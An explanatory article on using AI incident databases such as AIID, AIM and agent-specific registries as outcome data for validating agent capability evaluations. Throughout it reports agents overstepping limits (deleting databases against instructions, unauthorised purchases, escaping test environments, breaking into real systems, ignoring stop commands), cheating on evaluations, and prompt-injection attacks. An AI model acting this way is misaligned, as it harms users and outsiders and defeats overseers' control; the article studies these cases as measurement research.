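# Using public AI incident databases to test agent capability evaluations

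## Agent evaluations, outcome data and incident records

Besides answering questions, artificial intelligence (AI) systems now run commands, edit files, send messages and buy goods. Public evidence about how they perform comes from two sources. Developers and outside researchers test the systems and score the results. Journalists, courts, companies and users report cases in which the systems did damage, and incident databases collect those reports. In many fields that rely on tests, people eventually compare scores with later outcomes, but they have rarely done so for AI agents. Incident databases are an obvious source of data on those outcomes. Whether they are suitable depends on what the tests and the databases each count.

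### What an agent evaluation measures

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to act over several steps, with little or no human approval of each step. It is built around a model, usually one trained on huge amounts of text to produce language and code. The surrounding software, called the scaffold, gives the model its tools, memory, permissions and instructions. An agent tidying a company's files might list a folder, write a script, run it and read the result before choosing its next step, and a person may check the work only at the end.

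A capability evaluation tests what an agent can do under set conditions. This differs from the agent's propensity, which is what it tends to do in ordinary use. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents that work by typing commands into a computer can overcome an unexpected obstacle. The researchers took tasks that a strong agent had already solved, found something it had taken for granted in its successful attempts, and changed only that. In their simplest example, the agent has to save a file and assumes that it can write to the folder, so the researchers make the folder read-only. They keep the instructions and grading script the same and don't tell the agent about the change. They included a changed task in the evaluation only if the old solution now failed and some adapted solution still worked.

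The capability score is the share of attempts that succeed. On 87 tasks from a collection called Terminal-Bench 2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 88.8% of attempts at the original versions and 79.7% of attempts at versions with added obstacles. The obstacle score adds information because the original score was a poor guide to it. On a different set of 140 tasks, GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 on the originals (94.5% against 92.7%) but much worse on the versions with obstacles (61.9% against 74.7%).

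### Checking a score against outcomes

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) applies concepts from psychometrics, the science of mental testing, to agents. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. Criterion validity is whether the test's scores correlate with an external measure of the same thing, and predictive validity, one form of it, is whether the scores predict performance in real use. The outcome data serve as the external measure.

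College admission tests are a familiar example of tests that can be checked against later outcomes. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) compared scores on the two American admission tests, the SAT and ACT, with first-year grades at several very selective colleges. Students with the top SAT score of 1600 earned grades 0.43 points higher, on a four-point scale, than students with 1200. The lower-scoring students were also five times as likely to get at least one grade of C+ or below. High-school grades predicted much less. Students with a perfect 4.0 in high school earned college grades only 0.1 points higher than students with a 3.2. The study could not include rejected applicants, because the colleges have no grades for them.

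Something similar would be useful for AI because performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review by more than 100 experts, calls this the evaluation gap. In one of its examples, researchers further trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) stayed about the same.

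In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite two well-known incidents involving agents. An AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Rabanser and colleagues also tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

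*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which good test results did not carry over to practice. In one, a hospital warning system for sepsis did well in internal validation but then missed 67% of sepsis cases. Because the collection includes only such cases, it can show that the gap occurs in many fields but not how often a good score is followed by a poor outcome. Measuring that requires comparing many scores with the outcomes that followed, both good and bad. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of commonsense tests for language models, describes the relationship between benchmark scores and practical usefulness as still "relatively unmapped".

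The tests can also be flawed. Caban cites a review of ten popular agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven; in one set of airline-booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38%. If a score turned out to have no relation to incidents, the explanation could be a bad test rather than bad records.

### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a nonprofit archive, opened in November 2020. According to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, it had indexed more than 1,200 incidents and near misses by some point in 2025, 279 of them since the start of that year. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Near harm means that something outside the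 system prevented the damage. A robot's dangerous movement is therefore an incident if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot's own safeguard shuts it down. AIID also records dangers that have not yet led to any such event, which it calls "issues".

The other large collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), draws on news coverage. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm may be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of those harms.

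The case in which the worker cuts the robot's power is therefore an incident under one definition and a hazard under the other. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. Anyone combining the two databases first has to decide whether near misses count.

### Successes on one side, harms on the other

An evaluation records and grades every attempt, while an incident database contains only the occasions that went wrong badly enough for somebody to report them. The two sets of records barely overlap, because Atherton and McGregor normally exclude benchmark failures that stay inside testing. A more serious problem than the missing successes is that failure in a test and harm in the world can each occur without the other.

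| | No harm follows | Harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent gets past the obstacle** | The work is done, and no record exists | The agent unlocks a folder that somebody had locked on purpose; a record is possible |
| **The agent fails to get past it** | The user tries again, and no record exists | The agent deletes the wrong files while trying; a record is possible |

An evaluation compares the rows of this table, but an incident database covers only the right-hand column, and its records often don't show which row an event belongs in.

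In the read-only folder task, Singh and colleagues count it as a success if the agent restores write access and then saves its file, which is reasonable inside a sealed test environment. In a company, an administrator may have locked the folder because a backup was running or because the files were evidence in a dispute. An agent that issues the same command there finishes its task and causes an incident. They acknowledge that completing a task may involve harmful actions or breaches of operating rules, and they suggest future tests of whether agents respect access boundaries. Operator's unauthorised purchase probably belongs in the same upper-right cell, because the purchase went through. The Replit deletion is harder to place. An agent can delete a database because it misunderstands the situation or because it competently carries out a plan that nobody approved, and the deletion alone doesn't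 show which happened.

Averages make the mismatch larger, because incident databases consist largely of events that an average would hide. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a mean success rate counts a formatting error and a deleted file equally. They score safety separately, as one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. They leave this score out of their overall reliability figure so that good average behaviour can't hide a rare catastrophe.

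All this makes it hard to guess whether a higher score for overcoming unexpected obstacles goes with more incidents or fewer. This question will be the running example.

There is a decent argument that agents that handle obstacles better should cause fewer incidents. In the tests by Singh and colleagues, weaker agents more often repeated an approach that had already failed, while stronger ones worked out what had changed. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised the change in roughly 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. An agent that understands why it can't save a file to a folder seems less likely to start deleting things at random. The argument for more incidents is that some obstacles are deliberate restrictions, and an agent that is good at getting past obstacles will get past those too. Both effects can occur in the same agent,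 and they may partly cancel out in the incident totals.

### What outcome data must supply

Suppose someone simply counts the records for each agent. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain why the count misleads: it mixes how much people use a system, how often the use does harm, and how readily anyone reports the harm. As a formula:

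*expected records = exposure × incident rate × reporting probability*

Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened. The incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of that use, and the reporting probability is the chance that an incident is recorded. Suppose agent A carries out 40 million tasks and causes 2 incidents per million, while agent B carries out 5 million tasks and causes 8 per million. If one incident in ten reaches the database, A has 8 records and B has 4, even though B's incident rate is four times as high.

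Outcome data for agents must include a defined event, a known probability that the event is reported, an identified system, and a measure of exposure. College grades easily meet all four requirements. A grade is a defined event, nearly every enrolled student gets one, the transcript carries the student's name, and every student has taken about a year of courses. These requirements are all harder to meet with incident records.

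Defining the event to count is difficult because one database record can cover many events. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two records for 2024, representing two cases, and twelve for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Some of the 2025 records combined many cases, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users, and three others described safety tests. The sixfold increase in records therefore doesn't show how much the number of events changed.

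Atherton and McGregor expect reporting to overrepresent prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language coverage, and to underrepresent harm inside private organisations. The underrepresentation of private harm is a problem for studying agents, which do much of their work on company systems. If an agent wrecks a firm's internal files and the firm restores them overnight, the public may never hear of it, so a lack of recorded incidents is not evidence that agents have caused no harm.

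Identifying the system means establishing which model, scaffold and settings were in use, because a capability score applies only to that combination. When Singh and colleagues kept the scaffold fixed and raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4-mini (roughly, how much working-out the model does before it acts) from low to high, its score on the obstacle tasks rose from 41.5% to 61.9%. A brand name in a news story is not enough to identify the system, since a product can keep its name for years while the underlying technology changes.

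Finally, the measure of exposure has to fit the question. Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur, and they suggest writing every question in the form "among these subjects with this opportunity, how many of these events per period?" In the running example, the question becomes "among agent runs that meet an unexpected obstacle, how many cause harm each month?" Total users or total tasks would be a possibly poor substitute for the number of such runs, since an agent that people trust with messier work will meet more obstacles.

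### Three uses of incidents

How much the gaps matter depends on how the incidents are used. The least demanding use is to show that something can happen, which takes only one well-documented case. The Replit deletion shows that a coding agent can destroy a live database against instructions, regardless of the exposure or the number of similar cases that went unreported. It does not show how common such deletions are.

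To rank systems by incident rate, the analyst also needs to know their relative exposure, but not the reporting probability, as long as it is the same for all of them. In the invented example, dividing records by tasks gives B four times A's incident rate, whether one incident in ten reaches the database or one in a hundred. The comparison fails if reporters follow A more closely than B. Atherton and McGregor warn against presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure and a clear account of coverage bias.

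Estimating a rate, such as 8 incidents per million tasks, requires all four ingredients, including the reporting probability. If an analyst assumes that one incident in ten is recorded when the true figure is one in a hundred, the estimated rate will be a tenth of the true rate.

Validating a score is closer to ranking models. Researchers can test whether models that are better at overcoming obstacles have more or fewer incidents per task without knowing any model's true incident rate. The comparison requires several identified models, a usable measure of exposure for each, and some reason to think that reporting does not rise or fall with the score. The last condition looks doubtful because many of the highest-scoring models come from very prominent companies, whose incidents are most likely to make the news.

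## Choosing a database: how each one collects its entries

Four public collections cover AI incidents of every kind: AIID, AIM, the AIAAIC repository and the MIT AI Incident Tracker. They differ in what counts as one entry. Researchers who count entries adopt one of these definitions, often without noticing, so it helps to know first how an event gets into each collection.

### AIID: readers submit, editors decide

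An AIID record begins when someone submits a source, usually a news article but sometimes a court filing, an academic paper or a social media post. Mengesha and colleagues report that the database had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit what they happen to read, although some set up keyword alerts or search in other languages. AIID's coverage therefore depends heavily on what those 123 people read.

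An editor then decides whether the source describes an incident. Atherton and McGregor give editors five things to check: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, that system's role in causing the event, harm or a credible near miss, and adequate evidence. To judge causation, they suggest asking whether the same harm would probably have happened without the AI.

The editor also searches the existing records. If the event is already there, the editor adds the new source to its record as another "report", and does the same for any later lawsuit, recall or apology. Only a new event gets a new incident ID, with its own title, date, short description and tags for the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved.

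The AI Incident Database groups reports of the same event under one ID. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly broke into a real company's systems during a cybersecurity test because the company's web domain matched that of a fictional target. The database lists 16 reports of this event under one ID. Editors also separate events that news coverage combines. When a coding agent published a blog post attacking a maintainer of the software library Matplotlib, the news site Ars Technica covered the story and then retracted its article, which contained apparently AI-generated quotations. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the blog post and the retracted article as two incidents.

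Even so, one ID does not always mean one event. Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and the case has a single ID. Editors can also file a repeat as a "variant" of an earlier incident if the system, cause and harm are similar. If an agent wiped databases at ten firms in much the same way, the result could be one incident with nine variants. Conversely, a coordinated campaign and one attack within it may each have an ID, sometimes based on the same article. An incident rate has to include repeats, so a researcher needs to open the records and count the events in them.

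Entries can also arrive long after the incident. An agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of an alignment director at Meta in February 2026, ignoring her commands to stop, and the case got its ID between May and July. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021. Some late entries come from deliberate searches. In early 2026 Atherton searched Balkan news sources for incidents the database had missed, and reports about an election in Kosovo later prompted a search of that country's older coverage. Atherton warns against using the resulting clusters to judge how often harm occurs. If an editor spent a month looking for old coding-agent failures, AIID's entries for those would surge too.

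### Why 2025 has more than one total

Because editors keep adding old events, AIID has no final total for any year. Voice&Data and TechRound both reported 346 incidents for 2025, a figure from an analysis of the database by the news site Cybernews. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index report, gives 362 for 2025 and 233 for 2024. According to a footnote in the chapter, incident counts keep changing, even for past years, so published totals may not match the database. The chapter doesn't discuss the figure of 346, but counts made on different dates could easily differ by 16.

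The 2025 total has grown since. AIID added 148 IDs between May and July 2026, and at least 37 of them are dated 2025. Stanford HAI's figures for AIM stop in January 2026, so its AIID count probably also dates from early that year. If so, those 37 entries alone would bring the 2025 total to about 399, or 10% more than the AI Index figure, unless editors have merged or removed other records.

A shortfall of 10% probably affects newer agents more, because editors have had less time to find incidents that involve them. An equal shortfall across all agents would do little damage, but an uneven one can distort comparisons between them. Suppose an older agent and a newer one each cause 20 incidents that will eventually reach AIID. If editors have entered 18 for the older agent and 10 for the newer one by the day of the download, the newer agent will look almost twice as safe. Newer agents also tend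 to have higher capability scores, so a study that used every record available that day could wrongly conclude that more capable agents cause fewer incidents.

One remedy is to give every event the same amount of time to reach the database, for example by counting only incidents that editors entered within six months of the event and leaving out events less than six months old. AIID's numbering makes this roughly possible, since the IDs run in order and the roundups give the range for each quarter. Atherton lists 1254 to 1361 for November 2025 to January 2026, and the next two roundups cover 1362 to 1470 and 1471 to 1618. A researcher can therefore tell within about three months when an incident entered the database. Records usually give the date of the event, though at least three of the 148 incidents in the latest roundup have none.

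Whatever the rule, the study should state its download date. Atherton and McGregor point out that even one company's counts can change without any new incident, because editors merge duplicate names and correct old tags.

### AIM: software groups and labels the news

AIM collects its entries automatically. The OECD describes a process that runs every day:

1. Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into clusters. AIM takes the clusters that carry AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
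2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, filters out clusters that seem to have nothing to do with incidents or hazards. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Both models work from Event Registry's summaries.
3. The models then classify the individual articles, and the most common label wins. If a cluster begins as an incident but two of its three articles come out as hazards, the whole cluster becomes a hazard.
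4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and labels from three articles by highly ranked news outlets.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, it becomes a new entry.

AIM's main weakness for counting incidents is its time window. The software processes events that are one to four days old and adds further articles for only four days after an event. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to end up as separate events. An agent incident can stay in the news for months, as the company publishes its investigation and customers sue. AIID's editors would add those stories to the original record, but AIM could create a new entry for each one. The comparison in step 5 should catch some of these duplicates, but Mengesha and colleagues still found many.

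The window also affects what an entry contains. AIM's summary and labels date from the day of entry, so if a company names the responsible model two weeks later, the original entry will probably lack the name. AIID's editors revise their tags when such details come out, which is a considerable advantage for a study that must link each incident to a particular model.

It is easy to find errors in AIM, both where it splits related material across entries and where it combines unrelated matters in one. Its entries for 10 and 11 September 2026 both describe hostile groups misusing Claude, and they appear to come from the same disclosure by Anthropic. An entry from 4 September combines a copyright lawsuit over news articles with an unrelated security breach, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

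Many entries also don't involve the kind of event an evaluation could predict. Among 16 consecutive entries from the first half of September 2026, eight were hazards. Four of those eight were only statements about the future, made by a bank's chief executive, a central banker, experts at a security forum, and two men who disagreed about whether AI would crash the price of Bitcoin. A researcher can filter out hazards, but this is slightly risky because, under the majority rule in step 3, a real loss may be labeled a hazard if most of the articles about it focus on what might happen next.

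AIM is much larger than AIID. In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM, and 1,460 incidents in AIID. The online listing, OECD's *AIM* (2025), had about 17,048 incidents and hazards by mid-September 2026 and about 18,100 by early October. That is roughly 58 new entries a day, but the OECD's description of its method gives an average of about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. Some of the increase may come from old material. AIM used older machine-learning techniques before November 2024, and the OECD has been relabelling entries from that period with its current method. Until it finishes, any trend that crosses November 2024 may partly reflect the change of method.

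### One question, two databases

Mengesha and colleagues searched both AIID and AIM for chatbot conversations about self-harm, which gives some idea of how much the collection process matters. They first narrowed the AIM search to American incidents that involved chatbots or generated content and led to death, injury or psychological harm.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID, matching records | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
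| AIID, individual cases only | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| AIM, matching records | 8 | 77 | almost 10 times |
| AIM, individual cases only | 1 | 3 | 3 times |

The "individual cases" rows leave out duplicates and composite stories (articles about a general pattern rather than one person). In AIID they also leave out the three safety tests. These exclusions reduced AIM's 85 matching records to four cases and AIID's 14 to eight.

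Both databases show threefold growth once duplicates and composites are removed, but this match is weak evidence. AIM's figure is based on a single case in 2024, and one more that year would have halved the growth. The AIM search also used extra filters, which may have removed some genuine cases.

The fall from 77 records to three cases is too large to dismiss in this way. Anyone who had used AIM's raw count as outcome data would mostly have measured how much the press wrote about chatbots and suicide. The formula in the previous section assumed that each incident produces one record or none. For AIM, the reporting probability has to give way to the average number of records per incident:

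*expected records = exposure × incident rate × records per incident*

The last term can be greater than one, and it rises the longer the coverage lasts. Suppose two agents each destroy one customer's files. One agent comes from a famous company, and news outlets return to the story when there is an apology, an investigation and a lawsuit, so AIM records five entries. The other comes from a small firm, and AIM records one entry. The raw count makes the first agent look five times as harmful. If that agent also has the higher capability score, the duplicates alone make capability and harm appear linked.

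Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm, because so many incidents go unreported. This is a fair defence of using AIM for minimum totals, but not for comparing agents, because the amount of double counting differs from one agent to the next.

### AIAAIC and the MIT tracker

People select and write up the entries in AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), as they do for AIID. Its scope is wider and can include public disputes about algorithms and trouble with automation that few people would call AI. This makes it a reasonable place to look for agent incidents that the other databases missed, but its total is not comparable with theirs.

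The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label AIID's reports and adds no incidents of its own. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes the five labeling schemes. The model rates the severity of ten types of harm and assigns a risk level under the European Union's AI Act. It also labels the cause, including whether the harm was intentional, and places the incident in one of seven broad risk categories and one of 24 narrower ones. The severity ratings could help a study of agents, because without them a deleted holiday photo would count the same as a deleted hospital database.

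In June 2026 the tracker was using Claude Sonnet 4 to label incidents, and MIT planned to relabel the whole collection with a newer model and revised instructions after a small trial against human reviewers. An incident's severity rating may therefore change even if nobody has learned anything new about it. Because the tracker and AIID share the same reports, finding a pattern in both does not independently confirm it.

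### Which database for which purpose

The table compares the three collections that a study of agents is most likely to use.

| | AIID | AIM | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Counting unit** | An event or connected episode, as an editor defines it | A cluster of news articles from a few days | An AIID incident |
| **Source** | Submitted articles, filings and posts | News articles from Event Registry | AIID's reports |
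| **Delay** | Weeks to years | One to four days for new events | AIID's delay, plus the wait for labelling |
| **Bulk access** | Download of the complete database | Up to 100 results at a time | Online charts; the reports come with AIID's download |
| **Agent fields** | "AI agent systems" tag | Autonomy level, from a language model | None among the five schemes |

Neither agent field reliably identifies agent incidents by itself. Atherton and McGregor reserve AIID's tag for systems that demonstrably carried out consequential actions in several steps, which is close to the definition of an agent used here. But they don't require editors to add missing system tags to older records, so a search by tag will miss some early cases. AIM's highest autonomy level, for systems that act with no human in the loop, covers much more than agents. It appears on an entry about planned combat drones and on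 the central banker's warning, in which no system had done anything. No database has a field for whether an agent had met an obstacle, so somebody has to read the reports for the running example.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is the best starting point for comparing agents. Its editors keep later coverage with the original event and correct the details as more information emerges. It also offers its full contents for download, so other researchers can check the count against the same copy. However, the collection is small and uneven, and it runs months behind events.

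AIM is more useful as a search tool. It picks up stories within days and in many languages, and a researcher can check each promising entry against AIID and add the events missing from AIID to a single list. This work is tedious because AIM has no bulk download. Mengesha and colleagues had to search one period at a time and join the results. AIM's raw counts can be used to study how much attention the press gives to AI harm, provided that the study presents them as a measure of press attention.

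The choice of database hardly matters if the aim is only to show that an agent can cause a certain kind of harm, because the evidence comes from the underlying reports.

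## Picking out the incidents in which an agent acted

Most AIID records do not involve agents. The database's editors added 109 records between February and April 2026. In Atherton's breakdown of these, the largest group is deepfake scams and similar consumer fraud, with 22 records, followed by political misinformation, with 16. Agentic or operational software failures account for seven, or 6%.

Several of the seven incidents involve an agent deleting things. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reportedly wiped the servers, database and backups of DataTalks.Club, a course website. Google's Antigravity reportedly erased a user's entire D: drive while trying to clear one project's temporary files. In the mildest incident, an agent completed a small task that the maintainers of an open-source project had meant as practice for a new contributor.

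A count of seven may be slightly too low. Atherton files five other records under cybersecurity and notes that some of them also involve agents. In one, an autonomous agent run by a firm called CodeWall reportedly broke into a database behind the internal AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey. An agent clearly acted in that case, but Atherton's categories separate delegated work that went wrong from the use of AI for intrusion or abuse. The batch contains between seven and twelve agent incidents, depending on how many of the five a researcher accepts.

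### Whether the share has grown

For May to July 2026, Atherton merged the two groups and counted 11 records out of 148, or 7%, down from 11% in the previous batch. This fall means little because several agent incidents from late July missed the roundup's cutoff.

In April 2026, the AI Incident Database's page for the tag "Agentic AI system" listed eight incidents. By late November, the database had renamed the tag "AI agent systems" and applied it to at least 58 incidents. The table sorts the tagged records from 2026 batches by what their titles describe.

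| | February to April | May to July | After the July cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New IDs** | 109 | 148 | 228 |
| **With the agent tag** | 6 (6%) | 8 (5%) | at least 40 (18%) |
| Ordinary work gone wrong | 6 | 2 | 11 |
| Agent under test | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Misuse or attack | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Other or unclear | 0 | 1 | 9 |

The share of tagged records has roughly tripled, but the share in which an agent spoiled ordinary work has not grown, at 6% in the first batch and 5% in the last. Nearly all the growth comes from security tests that reached real systems, hackers who used agents, and AI companies' own agents turning up on other people's websites.

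This sorting is rough because a title can leave out a lot and editors apply the tag unevenly. The tag is missing from the CodeWall case and from an outage at Amazon's cloud business that Atherton counts among the seven agentic failures, but it appears on a case about Meta's use of AI in choosing whom to lay off.

Some of the rise also reflects a wave of disclosures. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists the announcements that followed after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. In late September, for example, the research lab Transluce reported that agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website in May and June. In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website in July. A chart of AIID records by date of entry would show these incidents as an autumn surge, although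 they happened in spring and summer.

### Lists built for agents

Several organisations keep separate lists of agent incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue, AIR, with 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. The researchers wanted to record details that general databases don't consistently capture, such as the agent's role, its tools and what triggered the event. They found 602 candidates by searching 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, court records and the press, then removed 115 by merging duplicates. Each record needs a source that the researchers could retrieve and a sentence quoted verbatim from it. They set aside another 52 leads that had no such source.

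AIR leaves out deepfakes, biased model outputs and disputes over training data, which make up much of AIID. It still covers more than its name suggests, including robots and self-driving vehicles, cases in which somebody attacked an AI system, and cases in which a person acted on an AI system's output. Kumar and colleagues count 336 records in which the agent itself acted and the system was generative (built on models that produce text, code or images). Of these, 81 involve realised harm, meaning that a real party suffered a consequence.

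*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention. The cases need not involve harm, and honest mistakes don't qualify, however much damage they do. If the agent that erased the D: drive got the folder wrong by mistake, the incident would not belong on the list.

Of the 44 cases, 18 come from METR's own capability evaluations. METR's staff found more than 100 solutions in which a model had cheated and chose the ones that seemed most interesting. Another 24 cases come from public documents, and METR believes most of those happened in real use. The other two came anonymously from companies.

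Readers cannot use METR's list to compare developers. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and the other three come from a single OpenAI blog post. A company that published less would have fewer entries. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which METR collected the cases, also says that the four participating companies could redact information about themselves or withdraw without public notice.

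Manifold Security had recorded 59 agent incidents in its ledger since July 2025. Companies and researchers disclosed 42 of them (71%) from July 2026 onward, so the ledger shows the same late surge as AIID's tag.

Both AIR and the Manifold ledger come from people with commercial interests. Manifold sells security for AI agents. Kumar and colleagues work for the software company Anaconda, and they acknowledge that their employer's sale of agent-security products gives them a conflict of interest in collecting and labelling records. Enkrypt AI holds the copyright on AIR's public site, the *Agent Incident Registry*, and asks people to contact it before reusing the data. A seller of security benefits if agents look dangerous, and perhaps especially if attacks look more common than accidents. In AIR's favour, Kumar and colleagues repeatedly warn against reading their counts as rates, and their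 strict definition of harm lowers the headline number.

A looser rule gives a far larger count. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project backed by the British government, collects posts on X in which people describe AI systems scheming or behaving in related ways. *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (Eastern Eye, 2026) reports that the project had recorded more than 1,600 incidents so far in 2026, most of them posted by software developers. In one case that is also in AIID, an agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class so that its user could have the place.

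### Did the agent act, or was it the target?

A researcher comparing incidents with capability scores has to decide which of these records to count, and the total depends heavily on four choices. One is whether to count only incidents in which the agent acted. In AIR, the agent acted in 380 of the 487 records. In 69 it was only the target, for example when somebody stole data from it, and in 36 a person acted on its output. The other two records cover tests that only drew out a response.

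Capability evaluations score what an agent does, so records in which the agent did nothing should be excluded. It is sometimes unclear whether an agent acted, and Kumar and colleagues mark 113 records as debatable. Depending on how they classify those, the share of records with realised harm, among those in which an agent acted, ranges from 27% to 42%.

*Agent acted* also includes incidents in which somebody attacked the agent by tricking it into acting. In May 2026 a user of X reportedly wrote an instruction in Morse code that led a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. This incident counts because the bot made the transfer.

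Researchers also have to decide whether to include physical machines. AIR has 44 records of robots, vehicles and similar machines that don't run on generative models, and 43 of those records involve realised harm. Including them raises the number of records in which an agent acted and harm was realised from 81 to 124. Tests of agents that type commands into a computer give no information about whether a robotaxi will hit a cyclist, so a study based on those tests should leave the machines out.

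### Did anyone suffer harm?

Requiring realised harm removes more records than any of the other choices. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the difference between realised and demonstrated harm with two events from 2025. Replit's agent deleted a live database, which is realised harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data. No customer is known to have lost anything, so AIR records that event as demonstrated only.

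How often AIR's records involve realised harm depends almost entirely on how the event became public. Kumar and colleagues divide this into four classes. *In the wild* means that somebody observed an actual attack, misuse or attempt. A *safety failure* happened without an attacker. A *responsible disclosure* is a product weakness that somebody found and reported, and a *research demonstration* is a researcher-led experiment.

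| How it became public | All records | Realised harm | Generative systems that acted | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) | 56 | 44 |
| Safety failure | 92 | 87 (95%) | 38 | 34 |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 (1%) | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) | 78 | 1 |
| **Total** | **487** | **184 (38%)** | **336** | **81 (24%)** |

The overall figure of 38% averages four very different percentages, weighted by the number of records in each class. If researchers had reported none of the 199 product weaknesses, the figure would be 182 out of 288, or 63%. If they had reported twice as many, with the same 1% causing harm, it would be 186 out of 686, or 27%. The number of records involving harm would be almost the same in both cases.

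A single prolific publisher can change the share of records with realised harm. Embrace The Red, an independent security-research site, is the first source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, and none of the 75 involves realised harm. Excluding that site raises the share from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

AIR therefore does not show that a quarter of agent failures do damage. More fundamentally, demonstrations are unsuitable as outcome data because they are tests themselves, so checking a capability score against them would mean comparing one set of tests with another.

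Some cases are hard to classify even under a strict rule. The false tip to the Philadelphia police went into a spam folder and never reached an investigator, so it looks more like a near miss. One of AIR's research demonstrations counts as realised because the code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part.

### Malfunction or misuse?

Of the 81 harmful records in which a generative system acted, 44 are in the wild and 34 are safety failures. In one well-known case of misuse, a group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state reportedly used Claude Code to automate 80 to 90% of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 targets, so the agent was working well by the attackers' standards.

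The distinction between attacks and ordinary work matters for the running example of agents that overcome unexpected obstacles. When an attacker directs the agent, the obstacles include other people's security, and an agent that is better at getting past them should do more damage. In ordinary work, the same ability could increase or reduce harm. If a study combined the two groups, the attacks might produce a link between capability and harm that provides no evidence about ordinary work, such as when an office worker asks an agent to tidy some files.

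Public reports don't always show which group a case belongs in. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that incident reporting relies mostly on public data, which leaves out information such as an agent's working notes and browsing history. Without the user's prompts, it can also be hard to tell whether an incident happened because the agent exceeded its instructions or because it followed bad ones.

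### In use or under test?

Test incidents account for a large part of the recent growth in AIID and for 18 of the 44 cases on METR's list. There are good reasons to exclude them. Cybersecurity testers usually ask the agent to break into something, which few ordinary users ask it to do. The number of test runs is also unrelated to the number of tasks that customers give the same model, so test incidents and incidents in use need separate measures of exposure.

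However, excluding them leaves out some of the clearest examples of agents dealing with obstacles, because those happened during tests. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, a research model could not reach the fictional company it was supposed to attack. It reportedly scanned about 9,000 other targets on the internet and broke into a real company's application, stopping only when it recognised that the target was real. The running example is about this kind of event, in which an agent meets an obstacle, finds a way around it and harms an outsider.

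It is probably best to keep such cases but count them separately. More generally, a researcher can record the answer to each of the four questions in its own column instead of deleting records. Someone who prefers a different rule can then recount without rereading every report.

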